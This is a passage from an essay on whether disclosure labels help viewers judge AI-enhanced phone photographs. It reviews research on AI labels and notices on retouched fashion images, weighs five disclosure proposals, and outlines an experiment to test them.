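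Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants more often believed false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs when AI-generated images were labelled. Labelling more AI-generated images would not solve this problem, because a correct system would still leave ordinary photographs unlabelled.

A label's effect also depends on what people believe about the content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used identical Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If nearly every phone picture carried an AI notice, people might stop reacting to it.

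### Notices on retouched fashion pictures

Some governments required similar notices on altered pictures before generative AI. Israel has required them on advertisements with digitally slimmed models since 2013, and since 2017 France has required the words "Photographie retouchée" on commercial pictures in which someone has altered a model's figure. Supporters hoped that viewers who knew a body was unreal would stop comparing themselves with it.

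Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers reviewed trials of notices on retouched pictures in *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020) and found no good support for using them. Tiggemann's *Digital modification and body image on social media* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about social media. People can accept that a picture is retouched and still feel worse after seeing it, just as readers accepted that AI had written a policy message and were still persuaded.

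These trials mainly measured how viewers felt about their own bodies. A notice that fails to protect someone's mood might still inform them, so notices on phone pictures could be useful. But the reviews suggest that telling people a picture was altered may not undo the impression it has already made.

*Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements* (2016), an eye-tracking study by Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, found that notices naming the retouched parts of the body drew women's eyes to those parts. This was unhelpful for body image, but a notice should direct attention in this way when someone is checking a house number that software may have redrawn.

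### Five proposals for better disclosure

**Naming what changed** has the most support, though all of it is indirect. Feng and colleagues' participants were better at judging deceptive pictures when the record revealed a composite, and Trattner and colleagues' readers felt better informed by fuller panels. Meta's panel already does some of this by distinguishing images that AI created from those it only modified, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should go further and signal whether a change matters to the audience. A phone maker can't know that in advance, but it can describe the change and let viewers decide whether it matters.

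A disclosure can also give the reason for using AI. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study by Li and Lu in which people responded more favourably to AI news images when the stated reason was protecting someone's privacy than when it was saving money. This finding may be useful to a publisher, but knowing the reason does not help anyone identify an invented detail.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, recommends that sites for checking pictures show where edits occurred, but it did not test this on viewers. Marking the edited area would work well for an erased passer-by. Generative zoom is harder, because the model may redraw the whole frame, and a simple map would then mark everything. A phone could instead run the model several times and shade the places where the results differ. In Android Authority's test, for example, the eight versions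 of one face differed. The shading would miss any error that the model repeats every time.

**Offering the original.** Young and colleagues also suggest showing thumbnails of the inputs, and Pixel phones already save the unprocessed zoom picture. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that provenance works best when people can inspect and challenge its claims. An original would help with this, because viewers could see for themselves that a sign was only a grey smudge before enhancement. But none of the experiments described here offered viewers the original of an enhanced photograph, and people might look at both versions and believe the sharper one.

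The case for telling the photographer at capture has not been tested. Kriesel wanted a similar warning before every scan on Xerox's machines. Websites can't strip out a notice shown on the phone's screen, and it reaches the person who has just seen the real scene and may still be able to walk closer. It doesn't help later viewers unless the photographer passes the information on, and owners who see it on every picture may learn to dismiss it.

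Unaltered pictures could be labelled too. Trattner and colleagues come closest to testing this, and found that credentials raised trust in genuine photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring it. Their participants were more likely to reject true claims than to accept false ones, so many people may need more help with believing than with doubting. YouTube has begun to show "Captured with a camera" on some videos with suitable records.

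This proposal also has the most dangerous failure, because the label would mark photos with invented craters as authentic if a maker classed its Moon mode as ordinary photography. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal attacks", in which someone makes authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic, and they advise showing the public only results that meet a high standard of certainty. But that standard concerns the security of the record rather than the accuracy of the picture.

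### The missing experiment

The studies above mostly treat a picture as either entirely real or entirely synthetic. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a related limitation of experiments that attach different source labels to the same material. People usually made all of that material, so researchers can measure the effect of the label but not of the true source. To learn whether disclosure works for phone enhancement, researchers would need pictures of real scenes in which the camera recorded some details and the software produced others.

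Researchers could photograph known targets, such as shopfronts, house numbers and parked cars, from a distance and then from close up. Participants would see the phone's enhanced version of the distant photo and answer questions about its details, such as whether the number on the door is 38. The phone would have got some of these details right and invented others. One group would see no notice. Each of the other groups would see either the current "Edited with AI tools" notice, a description of what changed, the changed area marked, or the original photo alongside.

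Tests of a notice should measure how well people tell right details from wrong ones, using an index such as d′, rather than how much they trust the picture. A notice that lowered trust in every detail equally would fail. Comparing two groups requires about 1,470 independent judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% correct. Seventy-four people judging 20 details each would provide that many, but one person's answers tend to be correlated, so a few hundred people per group would be safer.

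A second part would test the notice shown when a picture is taken. Researchers would lend people phones, ask them to find out something about a distant object, and show half of them an on-screen warning when the software had generated detail. They could then count how many in each group moved closer, took another picture or said they could not tell.
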